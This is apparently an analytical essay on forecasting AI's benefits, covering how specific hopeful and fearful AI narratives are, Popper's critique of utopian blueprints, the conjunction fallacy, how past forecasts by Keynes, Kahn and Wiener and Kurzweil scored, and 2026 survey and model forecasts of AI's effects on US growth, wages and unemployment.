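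Pérez-Urbina gave each relevant sentence in the texts one or more codes. For example, "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind" gets one code for treating technology as the driver of progress and another for promising a utopian future. The codes determine two scores for each text. *Adherence* is the number of points for the doctrine minus the number against it. *Balance* is the smaller of those numbers as a percentage of the larger. A text with 30 points for and 10 against would have an adherence of 20 and a balance of 33%. One-sided advocacy has high adherence and low balance, while a text with nearly equal points for and against has adherence near zero and high balance.

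The executives' views differed widely. After ChatGPT launched in late 2022, their views moved further apart, and overall support for the doctrine rose. The most common pattern combined utopian promises with claims that progress is inevitable. Executives also often mentioned a risk only to propose more technology as the answer.

This supports the suspicion that some of these texts are advocacy, but 14 texts is a small sample, and coding sentences takes a lot of judgement. Pérez-Urbina describes the two scores as heuristics for finding patterns, not as objective measures of what anyone believes. The scores also don't measure vagueness, since the sentence about prosperity could have received the same two codes even if it had included a poverty rate, a year and a data source.

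Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared hopeful and fearful texts, but only one of each. They took Andreessen's manifesto for technological optimism, a warning about extinction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) titled *The Problem*, and a DAIR Institute statement focused on the harm AI does now. They examined the hoped-for or feared future in each text, who would win or lose, what role technology would play, and whether people would have any choice, but not how specific the texts are.

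No study appears to have measured whether hopeful accounts of AI contain less detail than fearful ones. The impression that they do depends partly on which texts people compare. An essay by Altman looks very vague next to *AI 2027*. But Amodei's essay is much more specific than the passages that Oldenburg and Papyshev quote from MIRI, which contain no dates or numbers and include a warning that misaligned superintelligence will "disempower and wipe out humanity". In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, Sasha Mudd contrasts the grand utopia of Silicon Valley with "a disaster we cannot comprehend", which would be hard to describe in specific terms.

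A proper comparison would take fairly little work. Researchers could pair hopeful and fearful texts by the same kind of author, such as company heads or research groups, and split each text into separate claims. Two people could then independently record which of the seven parts each claim contains. They would know which claims were hopeful, but comparing their records would show how much the result depended on judgement.

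### Blueprints and coercion

Even if hopeful writers *can* be specific, perhaps they shouldn't be. The best-known argument for this comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who attacked what he called utopian engineering in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). It goes roughly like this:

1. A blueprint for a whole society requires a few people with a lot of central power to carry it out.
2. People disagree about the ideal society, and no scientific method can settle the disagreement. The planners therefore have to win over their opponents or crush them.
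3. The work takes so long that people's ideals may change before it is finished. To stay on course, the planners have to suppress criticism.
4. When everything changes at once and nobody dares to complain, the planners can't find out which of their changes did harm.

Popper recommended "piecemeal" reform instead, in which people attack the worst evils one at a time and compare the results with what they expected.

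Krier and Naam's complaints about AI 2040 resemble this argument, since both object to how much control the plan would give governments. Some of Popper's worry applies to any plan that has to hold for a decade while public opinion changes.

But leaving the future vague does not prevent coercion. Karl Marx mocked utopians for writing recipes for the cookshops of the future (McManus, 2026, *Utopia and the socialist imagination*), and regimes that claimed his authority coerced people on an enormous scale without much of a plan for the society they promised. A vague promise of paradise may even be more dangerous than a specific one, because nobody can show that the sacrifices made for it have failed to bring it closer.

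Karnofsky, who says he doesn't know Popper's arguments deeply, replies differently. He argues that people's strong views about how others should live and what should be illegal today can also lead them to think that the end justifies the means, yet few people conclude that nobody should debate present policy. This seems fair, although a promised paradise that lasts forever could justify larger sacrifices than a tax reform could.

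In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Stephen Cave (2026) also draws on the turmoil of the twentieth century, without giving up on utopia. Cave is academic director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, one of the two Cambridge centres behind *Core Central*. He wrote the essay for the DeepMind Institute, a platform that researchers at Google and Google DeepMind started. He argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and that society must decide which transformations it wants from AGI. He proposes a "pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope", in which AGI helps create the *conditions* for human flourishing.

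The conditions for flourishing are a better subject for forecasts than flourishing itself. Clean water, a long life and enough money help people with very different ideas of a good life, and statistics offices already measure all of them. Forecasters can also show humility by giving a probability below 100% and setting a date to check the forecast and admit any error.

### Stories that feel likelier than they are

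Another objection to detail, unrelated to politics, is that it can make a story *feel* more likely, even though by the conjunction rule an added event cannot make the whole story more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this effect in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983).

In their most famous experiment, they described a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The feminist bank teller was chosen by 85% of them, but it can't be the more probable option, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

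Perhaps some students took "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, or took "probable" to mean something like "fitting". When Tversky and Kahneman asked people which description they would rather bet on, the share who chose the feminist bank teller fell to 56%. So the wording matters, but more than half still chose the bet that could not be more likely to win.

Another of their experiments is closer to AI scenarios. In July 1982, they asked 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, about events in the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, while others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric means of their estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for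 the invasion and suspension together. Adding the invasion gave participants a reason for the suspension, and they rated the combination more than three times as likely as the suspension alone.

People also rated a disaster as more likely when its description was more specific. They gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% to an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

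A claim that AI will cure most cancers by 2040 may sound doubtful on its own. It will probably sound more reasonable at the end of a story in which two governments make a deal, the deal pays for automated laboratories, and the laboratories find the drugs, because each step seems to explain the next. Stories make frightening predictions sound more reasonable in the same way, so readers have reason to distrust detailed scenarios of both kinds, and optimists have no special reason to stay vague.

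A checkable forecast also contains a different kind of detail, such as a named cancer registry and a cut-off date, which narrows the claim without giving the reader a reason to believe it. Such detail therefore probably creates less of this illusion, although exact figures might themselves make a claim seem authoritative, which these experiments didn't test.

Tversky and Kahneman found a simple way to weaken the effect. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students made it higher. When the question was instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this mistake, presumably because counts make it easier to see that the second group is part of the first.

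Scenario writers could copy this. AI 2040 could open by asking readers to imagine 100 possible futures. On its authors' most hopeful estimate, governments adopt something like the plan in 20 of them, and 17 of those 20 avoid total catastrophe. Readers who see those numbers first are less likely to finish the story thinking it will happen.

### Measuring gains without prescribing lives

Popper objected to blueprints for an ideal society, but a forecast of measurable gains doesn't have to be one. A forecast that cancer deaths will halve, for example, doesn't prescribe how the survivors should live. Such forecasts also suit piecemeal reform, because reformers can't discover that a reform failed if they never said what it should achieve.

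One limit of specific forecasts is that they can become targets, and people then pursue the measure instead of what it is meant to track. Pérez-Urbina warns that technological fixes in schools can narrow education to "teaching to the test". A government that had promised a PISA score of 470 could reach it by drilling pupils in mathematics and neglecting everything else. It would help if people outside the government made the forecast and also forecast something that drilling would damage, such as how many pupils enjoy school.

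Every measure could also improve while life became disappointing. In *Humans Were Never in Control*, Hanania (2026) quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who describes the future that futurists expect as one where GDP rises a hundredfold or more but most people have little to look forward to. Hanania found Piper's essay annoying, and in his subtitle he tells readers to stop demanding the impossible, but her worry is a good reason not to rely on GDP.

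One way to meet it is to ask people whether they like what is happening and let them judge by their own idea of a good life. In the Blue Rose poll, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. An optimist who thinks that AI will soon make ordinary lives better could forecast that the share will be below 40% when the firm asks a similar sample the same question in 2030. The answers would depend on fears as well as benefits, so readers would also need to look at figures for health and income.

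Some goals concern freedom to choose later. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends keeping options open, for instance by delaying decisions about who governs space and by making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. This is nearly the opposite of a blueprint, and yet someone could still check whether it had happened. With an illustrative date and probability, a forecast might read:

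> If at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, sign a binding agreement on advanced AI by 31 December 2032, there is a 50% chance that the first signed version will include a date on which it lapses unless its members renew it. The official text will settle the question. The comparison forecast is the share of arms-control treaties signed since 1960 that included such a date.

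## How earlier optimistic forecasts fared when they were scored

Several people have scored some of the hopeful twentieth-century forecasts that have now come due. The scores depend heavily on who scores the forecasts and how literally they read them. Published figures for the forecaster Ray Kurzweil's accuracy, for example, range from 7% to 94%.

### Keynes on living standards and the 15-hour week

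In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that in a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. He was writing early in the Great Depression, when many people in Britain expected living standards to stagnate or fall. He reasoned mainly from compound growth. If the world's capital grew by 2% a year, it would increase about sevenfold in a century, and he thought technical efficiency was improving by more than 1% a year.

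The century ends in 2030, and this forecast has held up well so far. By the mid-2020s, real GDP per person was roughly five times its 1930 level in Britain and about seven times in the United States. The main ambiguity is the word "progressive". Argentina was richer than Italy or Spain in 1930, but its GDP per person has only about tripled since then, so a strict scorer would have to decide whether Keynes meant to include it.

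Keynes also imagined a 15-hour week, which would share out the remaining work and keep people occupied enough to be content. Full-time workers in Britain worked about 47 hours a week around 1930 and work about 37 now. Their hours have fallen by about a fifth, while a 15-hour week would have required a fall of about two-thirds.

The two predictions are much harder to fulfil together than separately. If the same share of people work, but for 15 hours instead of 47, then output per hour has to rise by a factor of

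4 × 47/15 ≈ 12.5 for a fourfold rise in living standards, and 8 × 47/15 ≈ 25 for an eightfold rise

which takes growth in productivity of 2.6% to 3.3% a year for a century. Britain has managed about 2%. At today's productivity, a 15-hour week would give the average Briton about 5 × 15/37 ≈ 2 times the 1930 standard of living. So people could have had Keynes's hours if they had given up most of the extra income, and very few of them chose to.

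Keynes did consider why people might keep working long hours. He separated absolute needs, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, from the desire to be better off than other people, which he thought might be insatiable. He expected people to satisfy their absolute needs and then turn to non-economic pursuits. But many of the things people now work for, such as air travel and mobile phones, were rare or didn't exist in 1930, and it is hard to say which kind of need they meet.

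Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, puts more weight on inequality. Average income rose as Keynes expected, but typical family income rose more slowly, so most people had less income to trade for leisure. This can't be the whole explanation, because the standard American working week stayed at about 40 hours between the late 1940s and the early 1970s, when typical family incomes roughly doubled. People have also taken some of their leisure as longer schooling, holidays and retirement, so a forecast of lifetime working hours would have fared better than one of weekly hours.

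There are two arguments against counting Keynes's 15-hour week as a failed forecast. The first is that he wrote "I would predict" about living standards, but said only that a 15-hour week "may" put off the problem of what to do with leisure. The second is that he said humanity could solve its economic problem within a century if there were no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War began nine years later, and the world's population has roughly quadrupled, so on a strict reading that part of his forecast is void. But incomes rose anyway, so the failed condition doesn't explain why people kept working more than 15 hours a week.

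### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who became a leading futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) reported how accurate the list had been in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes the method. Eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds independently rated every item:

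1. **Bingo**: a truly remarkable prediction that came true.
2. **Okay**: a good prediction that came true.
3. **Not yet**: it might still happen.
4. **Oops**: just wrong.
5. **What?**: as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted an item as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the items passed.

This rule mixes up whether a prediction came true with how impressive it was. If seven of eight judges rate an item "Okay" and one rates it "Not yet", the average is 2.125 and the item fails, although seven judges think it came true. If four judges say "Bingo" and four say "Not yet", the average is 2 and the item passes, although half the judges think it hasn't happened. A majority vote on whether each innovation had arrived would have been easier to interpret.

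Albright sorted the items into nine fields, including transport, health, materials and defence. About 80% of the items in computers and communication were correct, but in each of the other fields, fewer than half were. The four best-rated items were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread use of computers in business, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, the use of nuclear explosives for things like mining, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

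Computing probably did best because its components got cheaper and better at a fairly steady rate for decades, so forecasters could extend a trend, which they couldn't do for hibernation. If the same pattern holds for AI, we should trust forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do more than forecasts of the cures or cheap energy that follow. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from one 1967 list, but Altman's record so far is consistent with it because the novel insights he forecast arrived on time.

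Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list, but only 45% of the items came true. That hit rate might be respectable for such a varied list if they had been suitably unsure. Muehlhauser considers the charitable reading that they meant only that most items had a good chance, but he rejects it because the same book lists 25 "less likely" possibilities on which they would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Odds of 5 to 1 are a probability of 83%, so everything on the main list should have had a higher chance than that. If they had given each item 90%, their Brier score would be about 0.45, worse than the 0.25 for someone who said 50% every time.

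Muehlhauser's reading seems right to me, although Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. If they had put a percentage next to each item, readers wouldn't have to infer their confidence from a remark about betting.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil, an inventor known for his work on text scanning and speech recognition, made his predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He based them on his "law of accelerating returns". Fisher and Severini explain in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that he expects any single technology to grow exponentially and then level off, while its replacements keep overall progress exponential.

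Kurzweil has graded his own predictions at least twice. In early 2010 he counted 108 predictions in the book, according to *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, an IEEE Spectrum article by the science journalist John Rennie. By October, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, wasn't satisfied with the existing gradings, so he recruited volunteers to do another and published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He split the predictions into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated from "true" to "false". A separate group on Youtopia, a volunteering website, rated nearly all of the same statements.

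| Who graded | Number of predictions | True or nearly true | Partly true or undecided | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |

Leniency about dates can't explain most of the gap between Kurzweil's scoring and Armstrong's. Kurzweil counted 12 predictions as "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a couple of years, but without those his score is still 78%, and Armstrong also gave him two extra years.

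Much of it comes from how the graders read ordinary words. Kurzweil had predicted that most portable computers would not have keyboards, and he marked this correct because he counted music players, cameras and phones as computers. He marked as essentially correct his prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He counted the printer on a desk, and added that chips with several cores would soon push the total past a dozen. He based his claim that phone translation was "commonly used" on apps that had mostly appeared in the second half of 2009.

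Kurzweil also defended a prediction that three-dimensional chips would be common. According to a market survey Rennie cites, they would make up about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015, six years after the forecast date. Some of Kurzweil's interpretations are defensible, but nearly all of them favour him.

Armstrong's instructions, by contrast, called for strict scoring. In a companion post, also called *Assessing Kurzweil*, he told the volunteers to give no benefit of the doubt and to interpret words like "routinely" as a reader in 1999 would have. He also told them to count a prediction only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. That is a sensible test of whether a forecast was useful, but it is stricter than asking whether it came true.

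The choice of judges mattered even with similar instructions, since the two groups of volunteers differed by 12 percentage points. Armstrong had checked ten randomly chosen predictions and found five at least partly true. One volunteer rated all 172 statements, supplying almost a third of the 531 ratings, but giving each volunteer equal weight barely changed the results.

Scorers also have to judge how many predictions a passage contains. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, a score of 50%. Someone who treated the passage as a single prediction would have given it zero. A forecaster can therefore raise their hit rate by adding safe predictions to bold ones.

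### Why two reviews in 2022 disagreed

In 2022, two reviews of futurists' track records reached nearly opposite conclusions. Karnofsky wrote *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* in response to sceptics who dismiss arguments about the long-run effects of AI because people are supposedly hopeless at long-range prediction. The programmer Dan Luu wanted to find out which methods of prediction had worked, and found that the well-known futurists had poor records.

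Karnofsky asked a consultancy, Arb Research, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their fiction, not for having been right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction, and Karnofsky used the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. His percentages leave out ambiguous cases and near misses, which the middle column below counts as wrong.

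| Writer | Correct, without unclear cases | Correct, with unclear cases as wrong | Correct among difficult predictions, without unclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 32% | 28% | 6% |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky judged Asimov's predictions impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad, and called the overall record "fine". He thinks today's AI forecasts deserve more trust than these because the forecasters have spent far longer on them and state probabilities.

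Luu began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others were too vague to score. Luu attributed the futurists' poor results to their habit of applying one big idea to everything, usually exponential growth, and to their shallow knowledge of the fields they wrote about. Steve Yegge, a software engineer who wrote about his own industry, got about half of his nine predictions right. Luu also praised internal memos from the 1990s in which Microsoft executives worked out what the internet would do to their business. But Luu picked Yegge and Microsoft from memory because they had done well, and acknowledged that this could bias the comparison.

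The reviewers assessed different people and read predictions differently. Luu took each prediction literally, counted near misses as misses, and excluded predictions that something "may" happen. Arb marked at least one such prediction as correct. Luu's 7% score for Kurzweil comes from a Wikipedia list that covers several books and decades, so it isn't a regrading of the predictions for 2009. Whoever compiled the list may have preferred the most striking claims.

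They also disagreed about how to combine the ratings. Armstrong had repeated his exercise for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, with 34 people rating 105 statements. Karnofsky reports that 52% were flatly false, and that false or weakly false ratings outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. About 12% of the individual ratings were "true". Luu objected that if you average the ratings for each statement first, only 3 of the 105 round to "true".

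That is correct, but averaging pulls every disputed statement towards the middle. It also cuts the share of statements that round to "false" to 32 of 105, or 30%. Both methods are reasonable. The share of ratings describes how a typical judge would grade a typical statement, while the averages identify statements on which the judges nearly agreed. All five statements that every judge called false were about virtual reality or realistic remote presence.

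More fundamentally, Karnofsky and Luu disagree about what counts as a good record. Karnofsky asks whether people can make interesting long-range predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true, while Luu asks whether you should rely on someone's predictions. An investor who backs a hundred start-ups could make a lot of money by following a futurist who is right 10% of the time, but that record would be too unreliable for someone deciding how many hospitals to build.

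Neither reviewer had a comparison forecast from the time. A hit rate of 45% is very good if informed people would have given the events a 10% chance, but very poor if they would have given them 90%. Arb rated the difficulty of each prediction, but with hindsight. Forecasters can also score well by choosing easy questions. When Luu wrote, the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against people who made extreme claims.

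There has been little systematic scoring of forecasts since 2022, except for those about AI itself, such as AI 2027. That may change soon, because language models can now extract predictions from old books cheaply, and at least one project has started using these models to apply Arb's method to more authors.

### Which forecasts could be scored

In Albright's exercise, the judges agreed most about items like direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers and least about items like "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which would come true in almost any decade. Kurzweil's graders had the same trouble with "common" and "typically". With such words, it helps to ask whether the forecaster means that something exists, that a tenth of people have it, or that most people do.

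Including a number in a forecast makes it easier to score, but not more likely to be right. Kurzweil predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. IBM's Sequoia, the machine he cited in his defence, was due to start work in 2012. Critics called the prediction laughably wrong and Kurzweil called it a few years off, but they could agree on the size of the miss. His prediction that computers would be "embedded in clothing and jewelry" didn't specify how widespread this had to be, so nobody can say how many years late it was.

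Written rules help only if the forecaster accepts the result. In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made a $20,000 bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and the two men negotiated elaborate rules for it. Kurzweil has since written that if a computer passed in 2033, he would lose the money but his vision would still be "essentially correct". He has a point, because Kapor doubted much more than the exact year. But Kurzweil should have made a second forecast with a later date and a higher probability. Being four years late would then lower his score without counting as a complete failure.

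In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser has the impression that past futurists were fairly good at judging what would be technically feasible, but showed little ability to tell which working prototypes would become popular products. Keynes's essay fits this pattern, since he correctly predicted how much people could produce but not what they would do with it. Forecasts of AI's benefits often depend on people's choices too, such as whether patients, schools or employers will use a system that works.

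### The forecasts people remember

Remembered forecasts are not a fair sample of the forecasts people made, because people repeat the ones that now seem foolish or prescient and forget dull ones that came roughly true. They still repeat Geoffrey Hinton's warning that radiologists would soon be obsolete, which sounds foolish now, and the early calculations that rockets could put satellites into orbit, which look prescient.

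Luck can produce famous forecasters too. Suppose 1,000 people each make five independent predictions that have a 10% chance of coming true. About nine of them will get at least three right by chance. If only those nine write books about their predictions, readers will think long-range forecasting is much more accurate than it is.

Failures can also drop out of a movement's history. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had started from the growth of coal mining, predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini point out that most accounts of the idea of a technological singularity overlook him and start with the mathematician John von Neumann in the mid-twentieth century. Anyone who starts there misses an early case in which someone extended an exponential curve to a date that has now passed. (An admirer could reply that Adams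 was only a year or two early, and without a unit on his line it would be hard to prove otherwise.)

The best protection against cherry-picking is to score a complete list that someone published in advance. Kurzweil made this point when a blogger singled out seven of his predictions, and he was right that seven out of 108 show very little about his overall accuracy. Albright scored all 100 of Kahn and Wiener's items. But he chose their book because it was famous, and nobody seems to have scored the forgotten forecasts of 1967.

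## Work and income: forecasts to 2030 and 2050

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts of what will happen to the US economy by 2030 and 2050, which others can score later. The forecasts came from 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, and each participant took about eight hours to complete it.

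Participants gave an overall forecast for each quantity, and then a forecast for each of three scenarios about what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow.** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate.** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
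- **Rapid.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer and paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory.

A task counts only if AI can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person, but nobody has to be using AI for it yet. Participants estimated the chance that a panel of experts would choose each scenario as the best match for 2030. Unlike Amodei's "powerful AI", the condition therefore has a date and a panel to judge it. The panel may still find it hard to choose, because each scenario covers both software and robots, and robots have lagged well behind software.

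On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%.

### What economists expect

These are the economists' median forecasts. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and the labour share is the part of the economy's output that goes to workers. Growth is a five-year average.

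| Measure | Starting value | 2030 | 2030 if rapid | 2050 | 2050 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
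| Real median household income | $80,610 | $83,967 | $87,000 | $93,175 | $100,000 |
| Life satisfaction (0–10) | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

Growth of 2.5% is slightly more than most official and private forecasters expect, which is typically about 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. It may seem odd that economists think substantial progress in AI is likely but hardly change their growth forecast. The arithmetic is consistent, though. Their medians for 2030 are 2.0% growth in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one, and weighting these by the probabilities gives

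0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

So the low figure comes mainly from how economists expect even rapid AI progress to affect the economy. They most often explained it by saying that new technology takes time to spread. Electricity and personal computers took decades to show up in productivity figures. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of chips and power.

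Labor force participation in 2050 is 55.0% in the rapid scenario and 59.2% in the slow one. Karger and colleagues attribute this gap of 4.2 percentage points to AI. Among about 270 million adults, that is roughly 11 million people, which they round to 10 million. They note that the two worlds would probably differ in other ways too, so the gap isn't a clean estimate of AI's effect. It also doesn't show how many of those people would be glad to stop working.

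The income forecasts are less encouraging than the growth forecasts. By 2050, rapid AI progress would make the economy 25% larger than in the overall forecast, but the median household only 7% richer. The richest tenth would hold 80% of the country's wealth, a share they last held in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Economists also expect people to be slightly less satisfied with their lives if AI advances rapidly, but the difference is too small to draw conclusions from.

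### How much the forecasters disagree

The median forecasts don't show how uncertain the economists were. In the rapid scenario, their typical 80% interval for annual growth around 2050 runs from 1.0% to 7.0%, and for labor force participation from 45.5% to 61%. Pooling all their answers gives about a one in seven chance that participation falls below 45%. AI experts expected higher growth in that scenario than the economists did (5.3%), but also higher unemployment (8%).

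Karger and colleagues examined whether economists disagree about AI or about economics by breaking down the total variation in their forecasts of growth in 2030. Each economist's own uncertainty accounts for about 84% of the variation, disagreement about growth within a scenario for 16.1%, and disagreement about which scenario will happen for 0.3%. Agreeing on how capable AI will be would therefore resolve very little of their disagreement about growth. This result assumes that participants understood the scenarios in the same way. If one economist's "rapid" AI was much more capable than another's, some of the apparent disagreement about economics is really about AI.

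### Does rapid progress fit with 3.5% growth?

Some critics think growth in the rapid scenario would be far higher than forecast, including a superforecaster who took part in the survey and wrote about it in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026). In a related survey, they gave rapid progress a 49% chance and expected the US economy to grow by 32% a year between 2030 and 2050. That would multiply the economy by about 260 over 20 years, while growth of 3.5% a year would double it.

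One argument for rapid growth is that a larger workforce produces more, so AI that can replace workers would have the same effect as very fast population growth. Slow adoption would also matter less, because new companies run by AI could compete with those that are slow to reorganise. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* supports this argument. In its model, the world economy grows by 12% a year once AI has automated 40% of tasks, even with several sources of delay included.

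Economists can reply that the scenario describes what AI *can* do in 2030, and that laws, customers and power stations won't change as quickly. This reply is good for growth up to 2030 but weaker for 2050, when businesses would have had 20 years to adjust. One economist in the survey suggested that the boom might be over by then. If AI spread through the economy between 2040 and 2045, growth after 2045 could be ordinary. But the median economist expects 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, which is hard to reconcile with a boom in which AI and robots had taken over most tasks.

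The critic also doubts that the AI experts were typical. The researchers listed 2,209 people in the AI industry, but only 30 completed the survey. Those who expected the biggest changes may have been too busy to spend eight hours on it. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied too much on past growth because the survey displayed historical data prominently.

*Groupthink*, a blog post that praises the survey's openness, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the scenarios are too optimistic about AI. That criticism looks less convincing, at least for cognitive work, after AI's 2026 results in mathematics and cryptography. The panel's choice of scenario in 2030 should settle much of this dispute, but it won't show whether 3.5% growth was a sensible forecast for 2050.

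### From automated tasks to wages and unemployment

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030. Readers can check each step of a model, whereas a survey gives them people's conclusions. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Anton Korinek leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, so the model comes from a company that sells the technology.

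The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62% of workers and are exposed to AI. All other occupations, such as construction, are not. The "substantial" scenario for the start of 2030 works like this:

1. **Tasks.** AI can affect tasks that make up 30% of the economy's work, and people use it 40% of the time they do those tasks. AI is therefore involved in 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, or 12%, of all work.
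2. **Productivity.** Where people use AI, productivity rises by 57%, which is 0.45 in logarithms. Labour accounts for 60% of costs, so the productivity of the whole economy rises by about 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 ≈ 0.03, or 3%.
3. **Output.** Machines and computers become more useful, so businesses invest more, and the capital stock ends up 14% larger than without AI. Capital earns 40% of income, so this adds roughly another 5%. GDP is about 8% higher in total.
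4. **Labour share.** AI does three-quarters of its 12% without a worker, and one new human task appears for every four that it automates. The net loss is 0.12 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.07, or 7% of workers' tasks. The pay for those tasks goes to the owners of capital. After some smaller adjustments, the labour share falls from 60% to 56%.
5. **Wages.** Workers' total pay is their share multiplied by GDP. Compared with an economy without AI, it changes by a factor of 1.083 × 56.1/60 ≈ 1.01. Workers as a group gain only about 1%, although the economy is 8% larger.
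6. **Unemployment.** Some cognitive workers lose their jobs and have to look for work in other occupations, where they are at a disadvantage. Pay in cognitive jobs also falls too slowly to keep everyone employed. Unemployment among cognitive workers rises from 2.9% to 4.5%.

The other two scenarios use the same steps with different inputs:

| Start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
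| Share of all work involving AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
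| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the economy is a third larger than it would be without AI, but workers' share of it is a quarter smaller. Workers as a group therefore earn about the same as they would have otherwise, and essentially all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' lost income and leave everyone else more than 20% better off. The United States spends roughly that share of GDP on Social Security and Medicare combined.

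How workers fare depends not only on AI but also on how easily the economy can add capital and how quickly pay adjusts. If capital is easy to add, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 30% higher than without AI. If it isn't, the average wage is 9% lower. With fully flexible pay, only 2.6% of cognitive workers are unemployed, but their pay is 42% lower, which a forecast of unemployment alone would miss. With very rigid pay, they earn about 3% more, but 24% of them are unemployed.

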